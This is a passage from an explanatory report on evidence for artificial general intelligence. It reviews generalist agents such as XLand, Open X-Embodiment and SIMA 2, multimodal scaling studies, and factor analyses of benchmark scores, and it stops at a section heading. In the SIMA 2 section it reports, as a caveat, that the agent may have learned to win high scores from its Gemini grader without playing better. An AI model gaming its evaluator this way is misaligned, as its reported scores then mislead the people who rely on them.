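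Stooke and colleagues also found that fine-tuning for 100 million steps greatly improved the agent on a new game, while an agent trained from scratch often failed completely. The fine-tuning took only about 30 minutes of computing, but at two minutes per game, 100 million steps amount to about five months of continuous play. The result is therefore much less impressive by Chollet's standard, which counts practice, than by one that counts computing time.

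When the paper came out, one commenter in an online discussion called it the GPT-1 of goal-directed agents, after OpenAI's 2018 language model. The commenter expected that two more papers and perhaps a thousand times more computing would produce an agent as far ahead of XLand's as GPT-3 was of GPT-1. In January 2023, DeepMind published a clear successor, the Adaptive Agent, which could work out an unfamiliar XLand task in a few attempts without any change to its weights, but it was also limited to XLand. Much stronger agents arrived within a few years, as the commenter expected, but most of them were language models.

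The analogy probably failed because of data. OpenAI could go from GPT-1 to GPT-3 by training a larger network on more of the internet, where people had already written about almost everything. More computing in XLand only produces more games with coloured shapes, so an agent can't learn to book a flight or fix a program there unless somebody adds new kinds of content.

### Positive transfer between robots

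Gato showed little transfer, but it may have been too small for transfer to appear. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on this in *Open X-Embodiment*. Robotics laboratories usually train a separate model for each robot, and the collaboration tested whether recordings from one robot would help another. It pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded movements by 22 kinds of robot, but trained its experimental models only on data from nine kinds of robot arm. It then ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

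One of the models, RT-1-X, had only 35 million parameters. At laboratories with little data of their own, it beat the local method on four of five datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher. At laboratories with plenty of data, it did worse than the same network trained only on the local robot's data. On Google's robot, for example, its success rate was 73%, compared with 92% for the locally trained network. RT-2-X, which had 55 billion parameters, scored 91% on the same test. Adding data from other robots therefore made the small network perform worse but not the large one, which makes the objection about Gato's size more plausible.

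The clearest test of transfer had the Google robot perform tasks that appear in recordings of another robot, the WidowX, but not in its own. A 55-billion-parameter model whose only robot training data came from the Google robot succeeded 27.3% of the time. RT-2-X, which is the same size but was trained on data from all nine kinds of arm, succeeded 75.8% of the time. To test the cause, the team removed the main WidowX dataset and trained again. Success fell to 42.8%, so that dataset accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

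Its scope is narrow, though. Data from other robots made no difference to handling unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings (61% with the extra data, 62% without). All the robots were arms with grippers, and every trial used a robot that was in the training data. O'Neill and colleagues also had no rule for predicting when transfer would occur. Transfer from one robot arm to another shows that shared training can help with closely related tasks, which is much less than AGI would need.

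### New games and new robot tasks

The best recent evidence about unfamiliar tasks comes from Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes an agent that plays 3D video games from the screen alone, using a simulated keyboard and mouse. The SIMA team started with a small version of Gemini, which can process images as well as text. They fine-tuned it mostly on recordings of people playing, and included some of Gemini's original training data so that it would forget less. They then let it practise by trial and error on tasks where software could check the outcome. It trained in ten environments, seven of them commercial games, and on average its success rate was about twice that of its 2024 predecessor, SIMA 1.

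The team then tested the agent on two games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 managed two. It also did clearly better than SIMA 1 in ASKA, a 2024 Viking survival game. To see how hard the tasks were, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two, and recorded their first attempts. They completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. *SIMA 2* suggests that the agent is approaching the level of a human newcomer but warns against comparing the scores too directly. People failed mostly because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly. The people also learned so quickly that they were no longer newcomers after two or three tasks.

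The agent had not played these games before, but they were not entirely unfamiliar to it. The internet has a lot of text and pictures about Minecraft, and ASKA requires gathering, crafting and fighting, as many of the training games do.

SIMA 2 can also practise a new game without human demonstrations. In ASKA, one copy of Gemini generated tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, much like XLand's filter, and another scored the agent's attempts out of 100. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. In a version of the experiment with a fixed set of tasks, it passed fewer than a quarter at first and eventually passed them all. Its average score exceeded that of people with several hours of experience. But because Gemini's scores were used for both training and evaluation, the agent may partly have learned to get high scores from Gemini rather than to play better. More reassuringly,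 an agent trained this way got much further in the game than the original when a person gave it instructions, and it built a shelter within an hour.

Training the agent on games made it worse at other tasks. Relative to the original model's scores, its scores were 15% lower on a mathematics test, 20% lower on a science test and 8% lower on a coding test. The SIMA team calls these reductions modest, but a person would not expect learning a new game to lower their science score by a fifth.

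In robotics, the number of demonstrations needed per new task is a rough measure of progress. In 2023, *RoboCat* used between 100 and 1,000. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, a 2025 robot model built on Gemini, could learn some short tasks from as few as 100. For comparison, a person usually needs one or two to learn where to put a lunch box. The two models learned different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest a dramatic fall in the data that a new skill requires.

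Gemini Robotics 1.5, later in 2025, added a way to transfer movements between different robots, and companies have since invested heavily in data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a robot model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movement. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, presents its π0.7 model (2026) as a generalist with emergent capabilities, meaning skills that nobody trained directly. Large datasets make such claims harder to check, because it is hard to show that nothing in the training data closely resembles a supposedly new task.

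### Why language models became the generalists

By 2026, the AI systems with the widest range of uses were language models that could use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. They were not larger versions of Gato.

Gato needed recordings of an expert doing each task, which somebody had to produce, but text about most human activities already existed in huge quantities. Text also lets a user describe a new task without retraining the network. With tools, a model that only writes text can search, calculate and operate software, because each of these needs only a written command. A tool gives the model a new ability without using up any of its parameters, whereas in Gato hundreds of tasks had to share the same 1.18 billion.

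Robot experiments support this explanation. O'Neill and colleagues trained two five-billion-parameter versions of RT-2-X on the same robot data. One had already been trained on images and text from the web, and the other had no earlier training. On the tasks borrowed from the WidowX, the version with web training succeeded 48.7% of the time and the other 0%. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the scores were 47% and 1%. RT-2-X outputs its movements as text, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". This applies Gato's idea to a network already trained on web data. SIMA 2 similarly outputs its key presses as text. It could follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data were in English.

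*SIMA 2*, however, concludes that physical skill does not emerge from training on text and images and requires training of its own. Without any training on games, the small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. That conclusion may already be outdated. *Show-Harness* (2026) argues that a model for images and text can operate robots simply as an agent, given a suitable harness. If independent tests confirm this for a wide range of tasks, robot control would become another tool for language models.

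DeepMind's generalist agents got better at unfamiliar tasks even as the range of their training narrowed. Gato trained on 604 tasks, RoboCat on 253 and SIMA 2 in ten environments, so the number of training tasks or settings was a poor measure of progress. Like other landmark papers, Gato combined many choices, including one network, actions as tokens, imitation of specialists, a small model and fairly little text. Later researchers kept the first two and largely abandoned the rest. Nobody could have known from the paper which choices would last, so it is safer to wait for a few successors before extrapolating from a famous result.

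### How much a new generalist result should count

A single network that does 2,000 tasks should hardly change anyone's estimate of how close artificial general intelligence is if it was trained on all of them. We have known since Gato that one transformer can imitate many experts, so any laboratory with enough recordings could train such a network.

A generalist's result is more informative when compared with that of a specialist trained with the same amount of computing. Suppose both networks use 100 units. The specialist uses all 100 on Atari, while the generalist uses 10 on Atari and 90 on other tasks. If the generalist plays Atari just as well, it must have learned something useful for Atari from the other tasks, unless the specialist stopped improving after its first 10 units. Gato did worse in a comparison much like this one, with 23 games against the specialist's 44. If a laboratory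 reports only the generalist's scores, readers can't tell whether training on many tasks helped.

Success on unseen tasks is still stronger evidence, especially if outsiders choose the tasks after training has ended. Otherwise developers may unintentionally pick new tasks that resemble the old ones. Robotics researchers are working on finer tests, such as *MESA* (2026), a framework that covers generalisation to new combinations, meanings and spatial arrangements. ARC-AGI-3 tests language models on unfamiliar games. A good report would also include how much practice the network needed and how people did on their first attempt with the same instructions, as the SIMA team did.

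The strongest evidence of AGI, as Morris and colleagues define it, would be something like a network trained on office work and video games that learned to run a laboratory instrument from its manual in an afternoon, did as well as a new technician, and lost none of its earlier skills. None of the experiments from Gato to SIMA 2 comes close. To reach a newcomer's level on some tasks in games that resembled its training, SIMA 2 needed a period of practice in which a second model graded every attempt.

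## Multimodal models: whether combining text, images, sound and action adds generality

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound or robot actions. All the leading laboratories now offer one, and it can do jobs that a text-only model can't, such as reading a chart. Many people also think a network that learns from pictures and sound as well as words may get better at all three, just as a child learns what "heavy" means partly by lifting things. If so, each new kind of data would bring AGI closer by improving the model's existing abilities as well as adding new ones. Since 2023 researchers have tested this idea fairly directly, mostly on small models, by training networks that differ only in the data they receive.

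### Two ways to combine kinds of data

Engineers build many multimodal models by joining a language model trained on text to a separately trained vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a series of vectors. They add a small connecting layer that converts these vectors into the kind the language model uses for words, then train the combined system further on images with text. This design, called late fusion, saves money by reusing trained parts, but the language model does most of its learning before it receives any images.

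The alternative is early fusion, in which one network learns from all the data from the start and has hardly any parts reserved for images. The transformer processes the squares of a picture in the same sequence as words, much as Gato processed its game screens.

### When two kinds of data help each other

The first large study of how kinds of data interact came from Meta. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on models with between 8 million and 30 billion parameters. They used seven kinds of data: text, code, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of symbols. They converted everything into tokens and measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the tokens (lower is better). For one kind of data, they used a formula that other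 researchers had already fitted to language models:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. For a network trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, they added three terms:

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A′ ÷ N^α′ + B′ ÷ D^β′

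C is the most that the network's loss can fall because the two kinds of data share information, as speech and text do when both contain English sentences. The last two terms are the increase in loss from competition between the two kinds of data. A small network doesn't have enough capacity to learn both well, and too little data makes this worse. Both terms shrink as the network and the data grow, while C stays the same. Training on the two kinds of data together helps once C is larger than the sum of those terms.

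For example (with invented numbers), suppose that a small speech model has a loss of 3.4 and a text model of the same size has a loss of 2.6, for an average of 3.0. Training one network on both could lower the average loss by 0.10 through shared information, but raise it by 0.20 because speech and text compete within the network. The joint loss is then 3.10, so two separate networks would be better. With a much larger network and more data, the separate average might fall to 2.80 and the increase from competition to 0.07. If shared information still lowers the loss by 0.10, the joint loss is 2.77, and one network trained on both is better.

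Using a formula fitted on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, Aghajanyan and colleagues calculated that reaching the break-even point for speech and text with the least compute would take a model of about 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. They tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate speech and text models of the same size. This is a respectable prediction, though for only one pair of data types.

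The formula also implies that combining data can't improve on separate networks by more than C, however large the network becomes. The joint loss is an average, so it would fall even if text helped with speech but not the reverse. Finding out whether sound or pictures make a model better at reasoning requires a different experiment.

Two years later, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, compared early with late fusion by training 457 models of up to four billion parameters. Ten times as much computing lowered the loss by about 11% in both designs, nearly the same as for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on text alone. Early fusion needed fewer parameters to reach a given loss, and late fusion needed less data. On this evidence, the label "natively multimodal", which companies like to use in advertising, describes an engineering choice and is a poor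 guide to how general a model is.

### Whether images improve reasoning about text

Experiments in 2026 tested the two directions of transfer separately. For *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus roughly as many tokens of images and video. Adding video without captions made the network no worse at predicting text than the text-only network, and perhaps very slightly better. Adding captioned images made it slightly worse, probably because captions differ so much from ordinary prose.

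Visual data did little for language overall, but the benefit of text for vision was much clearer. When the team held the amount of visual data fixed and added text, the network generated better images. The team also trained one network on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of other data. The networks trained on a mixture answered the questions better, even when the other data was plain text.

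An overall score can hide improvement on particular tasks, however. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained all their models on 250 billion tokens of text and added up to 75 billion tokens of image data. The average score over 16 text tests hardly changed, but the models trained with images did better on questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words, and their lead grew with model size. With the largest share of image data, though, a model would need about 17% more computing to predict plain text as well as a text-only model does.

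This doesn't show that the pictures caused the improvement, because image data from the web include captions and surrounding text, which might have taught the models something about space. To control for this, the same group later trained pairs of models on identical text in the same order, but replaced every image with blank filler for one model in each pair (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *More Than Seeing*). At the largest size, the model trained with images scored 44.3% on spatial reasoning in words, and the one trained without them scored 39.9%. The gains were most consistent in locating objects, following routes and planning how to stack blocks, and much less consistent in geometry and everyday physics, where one might have expected pictures to help.

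Model size affected the score far more than images did. Without images, the score rose about 25 points, from 15.1% in the smallest model to 39.9% in the largest, while adding images raised it by about four. The gain from images also varied across the six sizes. It was 3.6 points in the second smallest model, only about 1.2 in two larger ones, and absent in one. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of this variation, since there was only one pair of models per size. The largest models in the experiment used only three billion parameters at a time, so the effect could be bigger or smaller in the models that leading laboratories sell.

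In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of what happens inside the networks. They took the difference between a model's average vector for text and its average vector for images, which gives a direction in the model's internal space. They then removed that direction from the model's internal vectors while it answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, which Meta trained on both text and images, accuracy on following written directions fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic rose slightly. Removing random directions from the vectors had no comparable effect.

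The multimodal model therefore uses something it learned from pictures when it reasons about space in words. Removing the same internal direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, lowered its accuracy on written directions by only two points. But the text-only versions of another family, Qwen, already relied on a similar direction, and training on images merely strengthened it, so a network can apparently learn some of this spatial structure from text. The experiment also shows only what the models use. A model that relied less on this direction might reason just as well by other means.

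Careless training on images can weaken a language model's other skills. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), tuning a small language model on image-and-text examples lowered its score on a school mathematics test by 23.5 points. Training it on video beforehand reduced the loss to 18.6 points. Other developers limit such losses by mixing plain text into the tuning data, but this experiment did not.

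*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) reports that models trained on images of document pages consistently outperformed models trained on text extracted from the same documents. The page images contained more of the documents' information, because text extraction discards figures, layout and typeset equations. This is a good reason to train on page images, but it isn't evidence that seeing the physical world improves reasoning.

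### Evidence of more general visual ability

Models that make video offer a stronger argument that multimodality brings AGI closer. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the company's Veo 3 model a picture and a written instruction, and took the video it generated as its answer. To solve a maze, for example, the model had to show a marker moving along a legal path to the exit. Veo 3 could also outline objects, detect edges and complete symmetrical patterns, although its developers had not explicitly trained it for these tasks. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

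Wiedemer and colleagues compare this to language models starting to translate and summarise without special training. The comparison is reasonable, since computer vision used to need a separate program for each of these tasks. But counting one success in ten is generous, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the ten videos is right. Nobody outside Google can check how many mazes were in the training videos, either.

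A second argument concerns what networks learn internally. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. When a vision model placed a photograph of a harbour close to certain other photographs, for example, they checked whether a language model placed its caption close to the captions of those same photographs. These groupings overlapped more when the language model was better at predicting text. Huh and colleagues suggest that all sufficiently good models are converging on one representation of reality.

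The overlap was still small, about 0.16 on a scale from zero to one, and Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether this is strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement. If they are right about convergence, it is also less favourable to multimodality than it first appears, because a language model that arrives at the same representation from text alone has less to gain from pictures.

### Tests that small children pass

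Other evidence suggests that today's models are rather poor at basic visual tasks. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 visual puzzles like those in young children's books, such as finding two identical shapes or following a line through a tangle. Adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, which put it well behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. On the tangled lines, it scored 13% and GPT-5.2 scored 32%, while adults scored about 90%. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scores over 90% on a well-known test of college-level questions with pictures.

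This may be partly because a model can often answer such college questions from the words alone. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model scored 42.9% on the same college test without seeing the pictures. A model can't rely on text in the same way to trace a tangled line, because hardly anybody describes the path of a particular squiggle in words. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked image and video generators to draw their solutions. This helped with tracing lines and spotting differences, although the generators were still unreliable. So models may fail partly because they have to turn the picture into words.

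These scores belong to models from around the end of 2025, and companies have replaced most of them since. Later tests still show a gap between models and people. In *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), the best model, again Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.5% on reasoning problems that depend on the picture, while people scored 71.4%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), one of the newest tests, has 2,876 questions that ordinary people find easy. The best of eight models answered 65.6% correctly in at least one of three tries, but only 27.5% of those that involved counting. The eight models were meant to be representative and may not include the strongest.

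*KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven and found that basic perception did not consistently improve with model size. Training on more puzzles may help more. Chen and colleagues collected another 1,400 to study the effect of training, and any laboratory could generate millions more. If scores rose suddenly after such training, that would be weak evidence of generality by Chollet's standard, since the children did not need to practise on thousands of tangled-line puzzles.

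This weakness matters more in some jobs than in others. Accountants rarely need to trace a curved line, but a model that can't count objects in a photograph or follow a wire through a diagram will make mistakes in warehouses, hospitals and engineering offices. A model that misreads a screen will also struggle to operate ordinary software.

### Whether general intelligence needs a model of the physical world

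These results are part of an older disagreement about what intelligence is for. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks general intelligence needs a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change, especially after an action. He thinks this system has to learn mostly from sensory data. *Beyond Language Modeling*, which he co-wrote, calls text "a lossy compression of reality" and warns that good text is running out while video is practically endless.

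LeCun has supported this view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 20 million bytes a second. That makes about 10^15 bytes, roughly fifty times as much as the text used to train the largest language models in 2024, when he made the comparison. One objection is that most of these bytes are redundant, since one moment of vision looks almost the same as the next. People who are blind from birth receive hardly any of this visual data and still become lawyers and mathematicians. LeCun's defenders can answer that blind people, unlike language models, also touch things and move around.

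Tong and colleagues found some experimental support for his view. They trained a network to predict a robot's next camera view from four frames and a movement written as text. To plan a route, software generated 120 possible series of movements and searched for one whose predicted final view resembled the goal. A network trained half on robot navigation and half on ordinary video planned better than one trained on twice as much navigation data. In a related experiment, performance levelled off once navigation made up 1% of the training data, so most of what the network needed evidently came from general data. Predicting the view around a corner is a modest achievement, though, and doesn't show whether the same method would work for knots, liquids or other people.

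Others argue that text contains more about the world than LeCun allows. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview that a model has to understand the reality that produced the next token to predict it well. The models that Wu and colleagues trained on blank filler fit this view, because they became much better at spatial reasoning without any visual information. A text model can also use tools. For example, it can run an engineering program to calculate how a bridge will bend, as a human engineer would.

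In his 2025 essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, Benjamin Spiegel argues that both text-only training and the usual multimodal designs are the wrong approach to AGI. Researchers have shown that a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello can form an internal representation of the board. Spiegel replies that Othello is a game of symbols that can be played with pencil and paper, unlike a physical task such as sweeping a floor. He thinks adding image and sound data to a language model doesn't help much, because it divides experience into separate streams and then tries to recombine them. He would start with a body that acts in an environment and let the ability to handle images and words develop from that.

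Spiegel's conclusion depends heavily on his definition. He holds that AGI must be able to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. By that definition, a system that did all kinds of written work as well as an expert but couldn't see, hear or control a machine would not be AGI. It could score at most 80% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, where visual and auditory processing count for 10% each. It might well qualify under the definition of Morris and colleagues, which leaves out physical tasks and requires only most cognitive ones. Under OpenAI's charter, the answer depends on whether "economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing.

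Much, but not all, of the dispute between LeCun and his critics would disappear if each side stated its definition. LeCun also expects a system without a good world model to fail at planning and common sense, even in conversation. Experiments can test this claim because it concerns cognitive work. Adding images raises spatial reasoning scores by a few points and general language scores by almost nothing, which is some evidence against the claim, at least for the small models and short tests that researchers have tried.

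### What a multimodal release adds

Any company with enough data and money can build a model that handles video and sound as well as text and pictures, so a laboratory's announcement of one provides almost no evidence about how close artificial general intelligence is. Better scores on written tests don't show that the added data helped unless the laboratory also trained a matching model without it, because a new model usually differs from the old one in size and training methods too.

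The release does matter under definitions that require perception, because a model that can't hear has an obvious gap. It fills that gap only as far as the new sense works, which tests like *HumanSightBench* can help measure. A model that did as well as ordinary adults on unfamiliar kinds of perception puzzles would be considerably more informative. Definitions that include physical work would still require something harder, which is for a robot to use what the model learned from video to do an unfamiliar chore.

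## Test scores across many subjects: one general ability or many separate ones

Laboratories usually announce a new model with a table of its scores on a dozen or more benchmarks, and the model usually beats its predecessor on nearly all of them. These gains may come from one general ability, which would also help with untested tasks. They may instead come from many separate abilities that developers improved at once, in which case the scores show little about how the model would do on other tasks. Psychologists have debated the same question about people for more than a century, and researchers have borrowed their methods to study models.

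### How to find a common component

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that they differ in a general intelligence, which he called g. The usual way to look for such a component is factor analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each test. The researcher puts all the tests on a common scale and calculates how strongly each pair correlates. The next step is to find the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between test takers. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. (Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis, a simpler relative of factor analysis, and several of the studies below use it.)

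If every pair of tests has the same correlation, the share of all the variation that this component accounts for is easy to work out:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

Here K is the number of tests and r is the correlation between them. With five unrelated tests (r = 0), the share is 20%, which is no more than any single test contributes. The share rises to 60% when r = 0.5 and to 92% when r = 0.9.

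The method detects only differences between test takers. If no model can do a certain task at all, every model gets the same score on it, and the task can't weaken the common component. The common component can therefore be strong even if every model lacks a particular ability.

### Studies of language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023) ran a factor analysis of language models' test scores in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. For the version published in 2024, they started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face and kept 591 after removing near-copies. Every pair of their 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

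Part of the difference comes from measurement. The models' tests had a median of 300 questions, and models don't get tired, so chance affected their scores less. But on the six shortest tests the average correlation was still 0.63. The narrow choice of tests probably matters more. All 12 relied on words or mathematics, and none measured visual processing, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac therefore avoided calling the factor artificial general intelligence. They also left open whether it was intelligence or only achievement, meaning good results in subjects the models had studied.

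Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, examined 77 base models, which are models before the extra training that turns them into chatbots. One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in their scores on eight benchmarks, and three together accounted for about 97%. The other two were most closely related to mathematical reasoning and programming.

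Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, published *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The analysis used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The share is probably lower than in the earlier studies because the tests were more varied, including operating a computer and understanding video.

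Epoch AI also found a smaller component, only just distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks with software but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which fits Anthropic's focus on programming and agents, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Many models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, so the exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern.

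Scores also correlate across subjects. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Researchers agree less about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with a 2023 study by Burnell and others that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number depends on which tests and models a researcher includes.

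### Why models good at one task are good at others

Differences in release date can make models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, even if the benchmarks don't depend on one general ability. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period show higher correlations. Similarly, if children aged four to sixteen took tests of reading, arithmetic and running, their scores would correlate strongly because the oldest children would do better at all three, but this would not show that reading and running depend on one ability.

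Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. He had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, and one component accounted for 90% of the variation. He then used each model's release date to predict its score on each benchmark, and analysed only how far the actual scores were above or below the predictions. The share fell to 77%, so most of the common component remained.

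Krakauer also argues that the component has weakened since early 2024, as laboratories have specialised. Its share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Seven models per period are too few to settle this, and his own statistical checks did not confirm a second factor. Some benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, and when scores bunch near 100%, correlations can fall even if the models are as general as before.

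Models released at the same time can still differ in scale. A laboratory may release a small model and a large one on the same day, and the large one will usually do better at everything. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models built in the same way, the main component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing used in training. Much of what looks like general intelligence in models may therefore be a measure of how much computing and data went into them. There is no close human parallel, because human brains vary far less in size than models do.

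Shared training data may also produce correlations. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a better or larger collection contains more chemistry, history and code at once. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear in test scores without any single general ability, as long as each test draws on a large sample of small abilities and the samples overlap. Psychologists still debate whether people have a single general ability, but g, the general factor in human scores, predicts results outside tests, including job performance and education. For models, the evidence is mostly that scores on some tests predict scores on others. Ruan and colleagues, for example, predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

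Epoch AI describes two explanations for the common component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability must be developed separately, but customers want all of them and developers have enough money to provide them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat stronger evidence.

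The difference matters a great deal for AGI. Suppose office work consists of 100 kinds of task and benchmarks cover 30 of them. If the common component is deep, a model that does well on those 30 will probably do well on most of the other 70. If it is contingent, developers still have to collect data and train for the other 70. We would expect a strong common component in either case, so finding one hardly changes the odds that AGI is near. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for, but laboratories keep their training data secret, so it is hard to tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

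### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the common component to give each model a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Its data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores existed, because people rarely run a new model on a test that is far too easy for it, and many old models are no longer worth testing on hard new ones.

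The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, connects them:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The score rises towards 100% as the model gets more capable, and it rises faster when the slope is steeper. The software starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy tests to the hard ones.

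Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, while a hard one has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. Model A took only the easy benchmark and scored 73%. The curve gives 73% when slope × (capability − difficulty) equals 1, so A's capability is 1.5. Model B took only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, which means its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 2. B is the more capable model, even though it scored lower and the two took different tests. The curves also predict that B would score 88% on the easy benchmark and A 12% on the hard one. Running those two tests would help test whether a single capability number is enough to predict a model's scores.

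The same example shows saturation. On the easy benchmark, a model with a capability of 4 should score 99.8% and one with a capability of 5 should score 99.97%. That difference is too small to measure in practice, so the index needs new, harder benchmarks to keep working. It had 41 benchmarks by mid-2026. Few models do well on new benchmarks at first, and the software tends to overestimate their difficulty.

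In the published data, a single ability score predicts a model's benchmark results fairly well but not perfectly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test with images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on the programming benchmark. Other rankings of models tend to give similar results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, found that two of its main results kept the same direction when it replaced the ECI with an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

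The index's units are partly arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty score leaves the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and objects that the distances between scores depend on modelling assumptions. Going from 150 to 170 may not be the same improvement as going from 130 to 150. The index can rank models over many years, which no single benchmark can do, but it covers only what its benchmarks test.

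### Profiles of separate abilities

A profile avoids some of these problems by reporting each ability separately. The best-known one comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, on the ten abilities in their definition of AGI:

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
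| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Long-term memory storage means retaining new information, such as a person's name from yesterday or the ending of a story from last week. Both models scored zero. People work around this by having the model reread a long record of earlier work or search through saved documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make models look more general than they are. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

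A straight line through the two totals would reach 100% in early 2029, but 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked were in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where the score had not risen since GPT-4. Gains in other areas can't make up those points. In August 2026 the framework's website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% total describes a model that was a year old by then. It is not a valid estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

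### Whether the weakest ability should decide

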